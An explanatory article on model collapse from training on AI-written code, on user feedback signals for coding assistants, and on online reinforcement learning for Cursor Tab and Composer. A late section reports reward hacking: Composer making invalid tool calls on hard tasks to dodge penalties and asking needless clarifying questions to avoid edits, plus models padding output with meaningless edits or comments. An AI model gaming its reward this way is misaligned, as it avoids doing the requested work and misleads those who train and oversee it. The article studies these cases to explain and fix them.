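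Both the average perplexity and its spread rose over the generations, so later models wrote code that was generally less predictable to the first one. This supports the idea that errors accumulate. It doesn't show a loss of variety, which would often make text more predictable. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many programs still worked. The name of the starting dataset, self-oss-instruct-sc2-exec-filter-50k, suggests that it was synthetic, although Evertz and colleagues call it real. If it was synthetic, they compared one generation of filtered synthetic code with ten generations of unfiltered code.

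### When a self-check stops checking

Song and colleagues proved that a self-check changes nothing if the model is equally likely to accept every program it tends to write. Suppose it writes 1,000 versions of `common`, 600 faulty and 400 correct. If it accepts 95% of each kind, 570 faulty and 380 correct versions go into training. If it accepts 25% of each, 150 faulty and 100 correct versions do. The mixture is 60% faulty either way, so the successor learns the same thing as it would without the check.

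Song and colleagues suspect that when a model checks its own code, its decisions gradually lose any connection with quality, because language models tend to favour text in their own style. As a model's programs become more alike, so do its ratings of them. In their clearest case, the model's ratings of its own programs rose while its benchmark scores fell.

The experiment nearly meets the theorem's condition, but the good-or-bad self-check always kept only the best-rated quarter of programs, so it could never approve everything. In the Qwen model's fifth round, 32.0% of the programs the self-check kept passed the looser test of running, compared with 33.4% in the run without review, so by that measure the self-check didn't help. Yet the model trained with it solved 20 HumanEval+ problems, compared with 7 for the model trained without review. Either the self-check selected for some quality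 that this test doesn't measure, or its advantage in the last round was due to chance.

### How much public code models write

These experiments are a limited guide to the future of code models because public repositories don't consist entirely of recent, unreviewed model output. However, models already write a large share of the code in them.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate how much Python code is AI-written. Most of their human-written examples dated from 2018, before capable code models existed. For each human-written function, one language model described it in English and another wrote a new function from the description. Because the two versions had the same purpose, the classifier had to learn differences in how people and models write. Given a random function of each kind, it rates the model's function as more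 likely to be AI-written 96.4% of the time.

An earlier version of *Who is using AI to code?* estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to GitHub in December 2024. The share was 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. The 2026 version in *Science* uses more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and puts the US share at 29%. Its abstract presents this as the current figure, but Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* dates it to the end of 2024.

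The share has probably risen since then. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) analyses 302,600 commits attributed to AI tools in 6,299 public repositories and finds a sharp increase from mid-2025. This count doesn't show the share of all code, and it excludes AI-written code that nobody labelled. Some companies report much higher figures for their own software. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites Google's claim in October 2024 that AI generates more than a quarter of its new code, and the claim by Anthropic's chief executive in September 2025 that Claude writes 70% to 90% of the company's code. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and outsiders can't normally scrape their private code for training.

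When models write 30% of new functions, their share of the training set is smaller than 30%, because GitHub keeps old files. Suppose a training set contains equal amounts of code from each of ten years. If models wrote none of the code in the first seven years and 10%, 20% and 30% in the last three, they wrote 6% of the total. The share is higher if people publish more code each year or if a company prefers recent files. Either way, generated code is added to the human code and doesn't replace it, so the human code from before 2021 remains available.

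Wu and colleagues' results are also fairly reassuring. In their framework, a model avoids collapse if all the models it learns from can be traced back, directly or through other models, to a stable source such as human data. A group of models trained only on each other's recent output would not meet this condition, but public repositories appear to, because code models learn from human code in pre-training.

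Recent code models offer some indirect evidence. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on data collected up to September 2025, when a good part of new public code was already AI-written, and still produced a capable model. That makes a severe effect at current levels unlikely, but better methods and more data could hide a mild one. To detect it, researchers could train two copies of a model on equal amounts of public code, one on code from before 2021 and the other on code from after 2024. They would also have to allow for newer libraries, which only the second copy would have seen.

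There is little sign so far that AI has narrowed the range of libraries people use. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same developers at different levels of AI use. When AI wrote 30% of their functions, developers introduced 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. This is a correlation, which may arise because developers turn to AI when they start something unfamiliar. The comparison also does not measure variety within functions, where models could still be making everyone's code more alike.

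### What people add before they publish

Song and colleagues took programs straight from the model, whereas developers usually discard bad suggestions, fix lines or run tests before publishing generated code. Song and colleagues also used the same prompts in every round, but developers choose their own tasks and keep asking for things that nobody had asked for the year before.

Discarding bad programs, like any other filter, can't add a program that the model never writes, but a developer can add one by fixing a program.

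A simple calculation shows how much review might be enough. Suppose 60% of the functions a model writes are correct. Reviewers catch some of the faulty ones, fix half of those they catch and discard the other half. The next model trains only on the published functions and copies them imperfectly, so a tenth of the functions it should get right come out wrong. The process then repeats.

| Faulty functions that reviewers catch | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
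| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 79% | 87% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% |
| None | 54% | 35% |

If reviewers catch 20% of faulty functions, they find 8 of the 40 in every 100. They fix 4 and discard 4, which leaves 64 correct functions out of 96, or two thirds. Imperfect copying brings the correct share back down to 60%.

These numbers are invented, and the real catch rate and copying loss are unknown. They also leave out older human code, which would slow the decline in the last row. But they show that review can prevent a decline without being thorough, as long as it removes errors faster than training adds them.

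The calculation assumes that reviewers catch all kinds of mistakes equally often, but people notice a crash much sooner than a wrong result in an unusual case. Review could therefore remove the obvious mistakes and miss the subtle ones, which would make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Many personal projects on GitHub probably get no review at all.

### When models do the reviewing

Models now review code as well as write it. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which GitHub counts 60 million code reviews by its Copilot assistant. They also cite studies in which language models missed many problems that human reviewers had flagged. A count of AI reviews doesn't show how many changes reached a repository without a person reading them, so it's hard to tell how far AI has replaced human reviewers.

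If models replaced human reviewers, the effect would depend on how closely their decisions matched human ones. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that an AI reviewer and a human reviewer accept the same program, and let z be the smallest share of the code model's programs that the human would accept for any task. Song and colleagues show that if ε is smaller than z, the sets of programs accepted by the AI and the human differ in at most ε/z of their contents.

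Suppose the AI and human reviewers never differ by more than 5 percentage points. The sets of programs they accept then differ by at most 10% if the human would accept half of what the model writes, but by as much as 50% if the human would accept only a tenth, because a few wrongly accepted programs then make up a large share of the total. An AI reviewer that works well for a good model may therefore be inadequate for a bad one. If a model started to decline, the same reviewer would become less able to stop it.

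An AI reviewer is most likely to fail when it has the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the code. A model that often writes `return list(set(shared))` may also rate that line as correct. A reviewer from another company could catch the error, although models trained on the same public code probably share some mistakes.

Code can also be checked independently without a human reading it. An AI reviewer that runs `common` on two copies of [6, 8, 1] gets the numbers back in the wrong order, even if it would have rated the code highly after only reading it. Compilers and existing test suites still reject some bad changes, and users report software that doesn't work. The worst case is when the same model writes the code, the tests and the review, and hardly anyone uses the software.

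Pull requests often record who approved a change and whether the tests passed, so companies that collect training data can favour changes with an identifiable human reviewer or a successful test run. An approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code, but it is better evidence that someone checked it than the file alone.

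## What acceptances, edits and replies reveal about code

A public repository sometimes shows that a person approved a change. The company whose product suggested the code can also see what the user did with it, provided the user lets it keep the records. Five signals are common in this data:

- An acceptance means that a user inserted a suggestion or kept an agent's change. It measures whether the code looked worth having at the time.
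- A correction is a change that the user makes to the model's code by hand. It shows where the user found fault and what they wanted instead.
- A dissatisfied reply is a message that rejects a response, reports a failure or asks for something different. It shows that the response fell short, and sometimes why.
- A rating, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, gives the user's overall opinion of a response.
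- Survival is the share of the model's code that remains in the next commit or after a set time. It measures whether anyone had a reason to change the code.

One session can produce all five. In the opening example, the developer accepted `common` and corrected its last line. Suppose the developer then asks the assistant to rename the lists from `l1` and `l2` to `first` and `second`, and it does. The whole job took a minute, so the developer clicks the thumbs-up button. Nobody changes the function for the next month.

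| Signal | Result for the original four lines |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptance | Positive |
| Correction | Last line wrong, right line supplied |
| Reply | Negative, but only about names |
| Rating | Positive |
| Survival | One line in four, or three in four if renaming doesn't count |

The signals disagree because they measure different mixtures of correctness, usefulness and preference. A program is correct if it does what the user asked on every valid input. It is useful if it helps the user finish the job. Preference is which of several correct programs the user would rather have. The original `common` was incorrect but useful, and the developer preferred other names. The corrected version would pass a test with either set of names, because tests mainly measure correctness.

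### Rejecting good advice

Developers often reject suggestions that are technically sound. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines 31,073 comments that received replies, from 239 GitHub repositories. The comments came from CodeRabbit, a tool that reviews pull requests and suggests changes. The researchers sorted 297 of them by hand, and GPT-5.1 labelled the rest. Its agreement with the researchers on the hand-sorted comments was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers accepted 36.4% of the suggestions, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

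In 42% of the rejections, the advice was valid but clashed with a deliberate trade-off or a personal preference. For example, CodeRabbit suggested error handling for a function that fetches data, and the developer replied that the prototype wasn't meant to have any. In the other 58%, the suggestion was mistaken, redundant or outside the scope of the change. One comment warned of an endless loop that the server already prevented.

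A company that treated every rejection as a sign of bad advice would therefore mislabel 42% of rejections, or nearly a quarter of all the comments in the study. The rejections are still useful evidence of what developers want. In the prototype example, the text of the reply makes clear that error handling should be left out of prototypes, but a model trained only on the rejection might learn to leave it out everywhere.

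Most comments get no reply, so the study covers only 9% of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit made in these repositories. The acceptance rate for all comments could be anywhere from 3.4%, if developers ignored the other comments, to 94%, if they silently acted on every one of those.

Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict rejections from the comment and the code. The best one found 87% of the rejections, and 68% of its predictions of rejection were right, which gives an F1 score of 76%. Always predicting rejection would score roughly 70%, so the comment and the code explain only a little of how a developer will respond.

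### What one acceptance shows about correctness

In a hypothetical example, 60% of a model's suggestions are correct, and users accept 40% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions, they accept 240 correct and 80 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted suggestions are correct. Of the 680 they decline, 360, or 53%, are correct.

If the chance that a suggestion is correct is p, the uncertainty about its correctness in bits is

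H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1−p) log2(1−p).

Before the user responds, uncertainty about whether the code is correct is H(0.6) = 0.971 bits. An acceptance lowers it to H(0.75) = 0.811, but a refusal raises it to H(0.53) = 0.998, because the odds are then almost even. The average uncertainty after a response is 0.32 × 0.811 + 0.68 × 0.998 = 0.938. One response therefore provides about 0.03 bits of information about correctness, while a perfect test provides the full 0.97.

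Detecting an improvement from a signal this noisy takes many responses. If a new version of the model is correct 65% of the time instead of 60%, and users otherwise behave as before, the accept rate rises from 32% to 33%. The company needs about 17,500 responses to each version before that one-point difference is twice its standard error. With perfect tests, it could detect the five-point difference in correctness just as clearly from about 750 programs per version.

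Collecting more acceptances can't show whether the new version is better if it changes how users judge code. Suppose it is still correct only 60% of the time, but its mistakes look more convincing and users accept 22.5% of them instead of 20%. The accept rate again rises to 33%, the same as for the version that is really better.

A correction carries more information because it shows a better answer. If the model writes the corrected `common` 25% of the time, learning that the developer wanted that version provides log2(1/0.25) = 2 bits, about 60 times as much as an acceptance or refusal. If the model writes it once in 1,000 attempts, the correction provides 10 bits. (These bits are about which program the user wanted, so they include preference as well as correctness.)

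Corrections are scarce, however, and users evidently discard an agent's code far more often than they fix it themselves. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 agent sessions from developers of public repositories who had agreed to log them. In sessions where the agent contributed code, 59.4% of what it wrote reached a commit. Users dropped about 30%, the agent rewrote about 8%, and users overwrote about 3% by hand. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that 59.0% of sessions in this collection contain changes by the user, but these changes include the user's own work as well as repairs.

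### Reading satisfaction from messages

Ratings are even scarcer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 responses, or 0.6%. The study therefore tested whether the tone of a user's next message could stand in for a rating. Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the tone of every message that followed a response. It tended to misread pasted error logs as complaints, so a second step removed any logs from messages labelled negative, and the model judged the remaining text again.

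About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, so the method found a signal 13 times as often as the rating buttons did. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases. The match was 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. Errors on neutral messages may matter most because such messages make up 75% of the total. If a quarter of the neutral labels were wrong, the method missed feedback in about 19% of all messages, more than twice the share in which it found any.

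Tone also poorly predicted whether developers kept using the assistant. A developer's average sentiment in one four-week period had a correlation of 0.15 with returning in the next, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Nam and colleagues add that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies a similar idea to 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant. A Qwen model read each session and labelled 535,737 rounds, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's response. It labelled 76.6% of users' reactions neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, leaving out opening requests. Errors in carrying out the task caused 56.6% of the complaints, and misunderstandings caused 21.1%. In one misunderstanding, the user wanted new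 text on a button in a popup, but the assistant changed a button in a list.

The Qwen model labeled only about 0.8% of the negative reactions as unfair to the assistant. This is weak evidence that users are nearly always right about code, because the model's input was the conversation with long tool outputs removed, which would often have been too little to determine whether a complaint was mistaken.

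Estimates of dissatisfaction vary widely with the method. Baumann and colleagues also used a language model to label messages, and found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts to Claude Code, compared with 20% in the Qwen data and 7% at Google. Their definition covers any correction, rejection or report of failure, however polite. The Qwen labeller was told to choose neutral when in doubt, and the Google method measured only emotional tone. Users, tasks and products differed too. Pushback doesn't mean that a session failed. A language model scored 87.5% of SWE-chat sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so many corrections are probably an ordinary part of steering an agent.

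Silence is even harder to interpret, because a user who moves on to the next task may be satisfied or may not have noticed a bug. *Conv-to-Bench* (dos Santos, Castro and colleagues, 2026) turned 387 programming conversations into checklists for testing models and did not count silence as approval. Of the 2,851 checklist items, 2,595 came from users' instructions and only 256 from their reactions. Users often added requirements over several messages. Their requests may tell us more about what they want than their responses to the code do.

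### Training on complaints

Even so, the reactions can improve a model. *The Verification Horizon* compares three ways to train on the labelled sessions. Plain fine-tuning imitates every response equally. A weighted version still imitates every response, but gives those that users liked a weight of 1.2 and those they rejected a weight of 0.8. The third method, Span-KTO, makes rejected responses less likely.

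Span-KTO treats the whole response to one request as a unit. It computes r, the log-probability of the response under the model in training minus its log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. It then subtracts z, a running average of r over recent responses. With the weights for liked and rejected responses both set to 1, the loss that training reduces is

- −σ(β(r − z)) for a response that the user liked
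- −σ(−β(r − z)) for a response that the user rejected,

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and β sets how quickly it rises. Training raises r for liked responses and lowers it for rejected ones. The push is strongest when r is near the average and fades as r moves away. At the best setting, β = 0.01, it falls to 7% of its maximum once r is 400 below the average. This keeps the model from spending its training on making already unlikely responses even less likely. The model simply imitates responses that drew a neutral reaction.

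On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 54.2% with plain fine-tuning, about 55% with weighting and 59.8% with Span-KTO. On an internal benchmark of software tasks, Span-KTO raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of the software it runs in, Span-KTO scored only slightly higher than weighting (67.4% versus 67.0%).

Throwing away the rejected responses made the model worse. The average score on three SWE-bench variants was 41.8% with plain fine-tuning, 44.4% with rejected responses weighted at 0.8, and 37.2% with them weighted at zero. A rejected response can still contain a lot of sound work, as `common` did. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because a weight of 0.5 gave 35.1%, lower than either neighbouring setting.

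These results show that the labels help a company that is already training on such sessions. They don't show how much the sessions themselves add, because the baseline also learned from them, and it imitated the responses that users had rejected. Span-KTO also differs from plain fine-tuning in its method as well as its use of labels. Training another copy with the labels shuffled would show how much of the gain came from what users thought. (Cursor uses users' responses differently, as rewards for reinforcement learning.)

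### Whether kept code is better code

To measure how well acceptance predicts correctness, researchers would need both users' responses and thorough test results for the same suggestions. None of these studies has both, but SWE-chat comes close because it includes a security scan. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code with sessions in which people and the agent both contributed. Users kept more of the agent's code in the first group (65.0% versus 55.9%), but the scanner also found more new vulnerabilities there (0.47 versus 0.15 per 1,000 committed lines).

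By this measure, users kept more code where it was less safe. Baumann and colleagues suggest that lighter scrutiny may explain the higher rate. The projects may also have differed, and a scanner detects only certain kinds of fault. But a company that rewarded its model for code that gets committed could end up rewarding it for working with careless users.

Estimates of how long code survives after a merge depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines in 215 repositories and compared agent and human code in 88 analyses. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed people changing its code sooner than human code when the researchers treated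 every line as independent. When the researchers accounted for one commit changing many lines in the same repository, only 3 analyses showed this, no more than after shuffling the labels.

A line can also survive because nobody reads or runs it, and people change correct lines when requirements change. Counting only bug fixes would help, but they are hard to identify. Labels based on keywords in commit messages agreed poorly with human labels (0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while labels from language models scored 0.69 to 0.72. Rahman and colleagues found that the two approaches led to different conclusions about why people change agent code.

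### Biases in usage data

Acceptances can become less informative about correctness as a model improves, because users miss subtle bugs more often than obvious ones. In the example where users accept 20% of wrong suggestions, they might accept 5% of those with obvious bugs and 35% of those with subtle bugs, with each kind making up half of the wrong suggestions. If the model replaces the obvious mistakes with correct code, 80% of its suggestions are correct. Users then accept 40% of correct suggestions and 35% of wrong ones, so the information in one response falls from 0.03 bits to about 0.001.

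People also accept code they intend to rewrite, because editing a rough draft is quicker than starting from nothing. A company can partly correct for this by checking how much of the accepted code remains at the next commit.

Acceptance also depends on the person. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) finds that suggestions tend to be accepted when the developer and project have high past acceptance rates, and when the user has an older version of the editor, which has nothing to do with whether the code is right. A company can reduce this bias by comparing responses from the same person or by showing users different model versions at random.

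Products may also withhold suggestions that users seem unlikely to want. Suppose users would accept 44% of one half of a model's suggestions and 20% of the other half. If the company hides the less popular half, the accept rate rises from 32% to 44% even though the model hasn't changed. The company also stops learning about the hidden half, unless it shows users a small random sample of those suggestions.

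Even for the suggestions it shows, a company sees only how users react to what the model actually did. In an example from *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), a user objects when an agent commits a change too early, but that objection would make no sense as a reply to an agent that waits. The paper therefore uses language models to infer from recorded sessions what each user wanted and to write new replies to other agents. In 89 sessions, an agent told to avoid the actions the original user had objected to did better than one told to repeat them in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. But the simulated users imitated the real ones only roughly. Their replies to the original agent scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real replies.

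Finally, usage data covers only people who use the product, and often an unusual group of them. The Google study left out people who had made ten or fewer requests, the Qwen sessions came from senior engineers, and the developers in SWE-chat had chosen to publish their logs. Dissatisfied people may also leave. If 20 of 100 users are unhappy and half of them stop using the product, the unhappy share falls from 20% to 11% even though the model hasn't improved.

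## Training a deployed model on its users' responses

Users' responses are often the most practical signal a company has for code completion, despite their biases. A completion tool may suggest half a line of code, which a test suite can't run on its own. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) concludes that, for such fragments, running code usually gives too sparse a reward or takes too many resources. But users accept or ignore suggestions all day, and a company can turn those responses into a reward.

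### How Cursor Tab learns when to stay silent

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the edit, and the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains this model on acceptances and rejections. At the time, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

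Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so code completion tools often use a separate filter to decide whether to show one. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the completion model itself to learn when to make a suggestion.

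In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

When a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, showing it has an expected reward of +0.15, compared with 0 for showing nothing. At a 10% chance, the expected reward falls to −0.15. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. To set a different threshold t, Cursor could give a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Its actual reward is more complicated and also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further edits elsewhere in the code.

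This reward does not measure correctness. In the earlier example, users accept 40% of correct suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.15 for showing a correct suggestion and -0.05 for showing a wrong one. If wrong suggestions become convincing enough for users to accept 35% of them, the average reward for showing one rises to 0.10, and training encourages the model to show them.

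Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The model acts partly at random, and training makes actions that earned a positive reward more likely and actions that earned a negative one less likely. In symbols,

∇J(θ) = E[R(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s,θ)].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J(θ) for its average reward, s for the state of the user's code and a for the model's action, which is either a particular suggestion or silence. R(s,a) is the reward for that action, and π(a|s,θ) is the probability that the model chooses it. The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward and averaging over many actions gives the direction in which the average reward rises fastest.

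Suppose the model has only one possible suggestion in some situation and shows it half the time. A single score determines that probability. Each acceptance raises the score by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and each rejection lowers it by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, before multiplying by the size of the training step. If users accept the suggestion 10% of the time, the changes over 100 showings add up to 3.75 − 11.25 = −7.5, and the model learns to show it less often. If they accept it 40% of the time, the total is 15 − 7.5 = +7.5, and the model learns to show it more often.

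### Why live training needs frequent releases

The formula averages over the current model's actions, but after an update, the records already collected come from the previous version. Suppose the old version suggested the faulty `common` 80% of the time and the correct one 20%, and an update reverses these shares. The old records now contain far too many faulty suggestions. A developer could correct for this by giving each faulty suggestion a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each correct one a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. But then a few heavily weighted records dominate the average and make it noisier, and no weighting can supply users' responses to a suggestion that the old version never made.

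Cursor releases each new version of its model to users and collects on-policy data, meaning data generated by the version being trained. In September 2025, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allowed 12 to 16 updates a day. Each update could draw on roughly 25 to 33 million requests, though the model showed no suggestion for many of them.

Even fresh data contains few user responses in situations where the model has learned not to make suggestions. If the model shows a suggestion 1% of the time instead of 50%, it gets one-fiftieth as many responses. Each response has about twice the effect on the score, so learning is about 25 times slower. A model that has wrongly stopped making suggestions in some situations will therefore take a long time to recover.

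### Fewer interruptions

Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

For example, suppose the old model makes 1,000 suggestions and users accept 300. In the same situations, the new model makes 790 suggestions and users accept 303, so rejections fall from 700 to 487. The total simplified reward rises from 50 to about 106, almost entirely because the new model makes fewer suggestions that users reject.

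The accept rate probably rose partly because the suggestions themselves had improved a little, and not only because the model made fewer of them. Removing 21% of the suggestions can raise the accept rate by at most 26.6% (1/0.79 = 1.266), and only if users would have rejected every one of them. If users would have accepted a tenth of the 210 suggestions removed from every 1,000, the model would have lost 21 acceptances, and the remaining 790 suggestions would have needed 24 more acceptances to reach 303.

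GitHub achieved much the same without training on live responses. Its *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) describes three releases of a model that does a similar job to Tab. GitHub ran an A/B test of each release against the version it replaced, sending a share of real requests to the new version. The last column below multiplies the two changes, assuming that both are relative and that the accept rate is a share of shown suggestions.

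| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's data still came from people at work. GitHub first trained a model on pull requests, but it tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an off-the-shelf language model. Pull requests leave out the order of edits, the abandoned attempts and the moments when no edit is needed. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company. Fine-tuning on these sessions produced its first model that beat the off-the-shelf ones, and a smaller, carefully selected set worked better than a larger one. These records evidently contained something that finished code lacked, but a group of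 volunteers was enough to collect them.

### A model in the user's place

GitHub later added reinforcement learning, using a large reasoning model to judge each suggestion. Such a model can score several suggestions for the same situation, whereas a live user normally responds to one. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft teams on a successor to these models, describes sampling eight responses per situation and comparing each one's score with a baseline from the same group. Live data has no such group, so a rejection might mean that the suggestion was bad or that the user would have rejected anything.

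The Microsoft researchers adjusted the judge using records of users accepting or dismissing suggestions. The judge assessed the recorded situations, and an agent studied the judge's errors and rewrote its instructions. After 24 rounds, the judge's false negatives had fallen by 8.4% and its false positives by 1.1%. These figures come from the same records that guided the rewriting, so the improvement on new situations may be smaller.

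RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open attempt to reproduce Cursor's method, but its evidence is weaker because a model replaced users as the judge. The developers modified an editor plugin to report an acceptance when the user pressed Tab and a rejection when the user didn't press it within ten seconds. They didn't have enough users, so DeepSeek-V3.1 scored the completions from 0 to 10. Training raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a Qwen model about twenty times its size. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave the test scores, so the small model may mainly have learned to produce completions that DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly.

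### From suggestions to an agent

In March 2026, Cursor announced that it was using the same approach for its Composer agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a simulated session can reproduce the computer quite faithfully but not the person directing the agent. Live training avoids the problem by using real people. Each cycle has five steps:

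1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new version on its test suites, including its internal benchmark, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Tab's users respond to a suggestion almost at once, but Composer's users may take up to an hour to respond to an edit. Cursor describes the reward as noisy even with on-policy data, and says training needs large batches to make progress.

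Cursor reports that in A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and latency fell by 10.3%. The changes in users' responses are small. If 20% of replies were dissatisfied before, as in the Qwen team's data, a 3.13% relative fall would mean about six fewer dissatisfied replies per 1,000. Cursor would need about 32,000 replies to each version for that difference to be twice its standard error, and more if the same people replied repeatedly.

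A company of Cursor's size could easily collect that many, but Cursor did not publish its sample sizes or margins of error. It also did not report the starting rates, how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, or the total gain over many cycles. Without the total, outsiders can't tell whether the gains from updates every five hours keep accumulating or mostly come early.

The missing margins of error matter because measures of this kind can vary a great deal. In one of Microsoft's A/B tests, the number of accepted suggestions per user was 2.63% lower with the new system, with a 95% margin of 9.35 percentage points either way. Dismissed suggestions were 16.00% higher, with a margin of 19.10 points. A test with margins that wide could not have detected changes as small as Cursor's. Cursor's measures may well vary less, since a few heavy users can distort a per-user count like Microsoft's,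 but nobody outside the company can check this.

### Escaping a penalty without doing the job

Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking from live training. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those failures.

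A model can learn to make broken tool calls on hard tasks without planning to. Suppose that on a hard task it makes a genuine attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. Most genuine attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. The two probabilities add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls, so training did not penalize them. Cursor fixed this by keeping them as negative examples.

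In the other hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so code that it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. It might ask a user who wanted the sorted common elements of two lists whether the result should be sorted.

A simple reward of this kind gives the model 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user undoes and 0 for a question. Asking a question then has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the user is less than 50% likely to keep the edit. Tab's reward also gives 0 for making no suggestion, but this is deliberate because Tab's users haven't requested one, whereas Composer's users have asked for a change.

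Some clarifying questions are useful, so Cursor didn't want to eliminate them. However, because of a quirk in its reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, but didn't publish the new formula. In the simple version, subtracting 0.2 from the reward for each question would lower the threshold for making an edit from 50% to 40%.

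### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Cursor acknowledges that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the product collects responses and converts them into rewards. But it argues that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving than a simulation, where cheating just produces a higher score. Cursor adds that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

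That condition fails whenever a model hacks its reward. Training did not penalize either of Composer's hacks as it should have, and Cursor says it caught the second through monitoring. Companies can also monitor simulated training, which is how Cursor caught Composer 2.5's workarounds on synthetic tasks.

Microsoft's researchers also caught a reward hack without live users. To encourage responses with several related edits, they tried adding 0.1 to the reward for two edits and 0.2 for three or more, and subtracting 0.1 for a single edit. The models began to add meaningless edits such as trivial comments. Models trained with the bonus had a median of 1.41 edits per response, compared with 1.33 without it, but their median accept rate, estimated by a judge model, was lower, at 30.7% compared with 34.4%. The researchers dropped the bonus, although they caution that the two groups of models differed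 in other ways. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an early version of the company's completion model also padded its suggestions with comments until GitHub penalised them.

Live users can also fail to expose a fault. In the second round of Microsoft's A/B tests, two candidates met all the numerical criteria. Further internal testing showed that they made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. Either users had tolerated these faults or the company's measures of user responses were too coarse to detect them.

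Cursor's argument is most convincing for behaviour that users notice immediately, such as needless questions. Training on users' responses does little to prevent code that looks right but is wrong, because a user who accepts the faulty `common` and moves on gives the model a positive reward.

### Learning from the code that users leave behind

A correction avoids part of this problem because it supplies a better answer. Tencent built a training method around such answers for CodeBuddy, its coding assistant. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe how it works:

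1. When the editor requests a completion, the system records the text before and after the cursor.
2. It follows the gap between these two pieces of text as the user types, accepts suggestions or changes them.
3. When the user moves to another file or alters the surrounding text, it takes whatever is in the gap as the final code.
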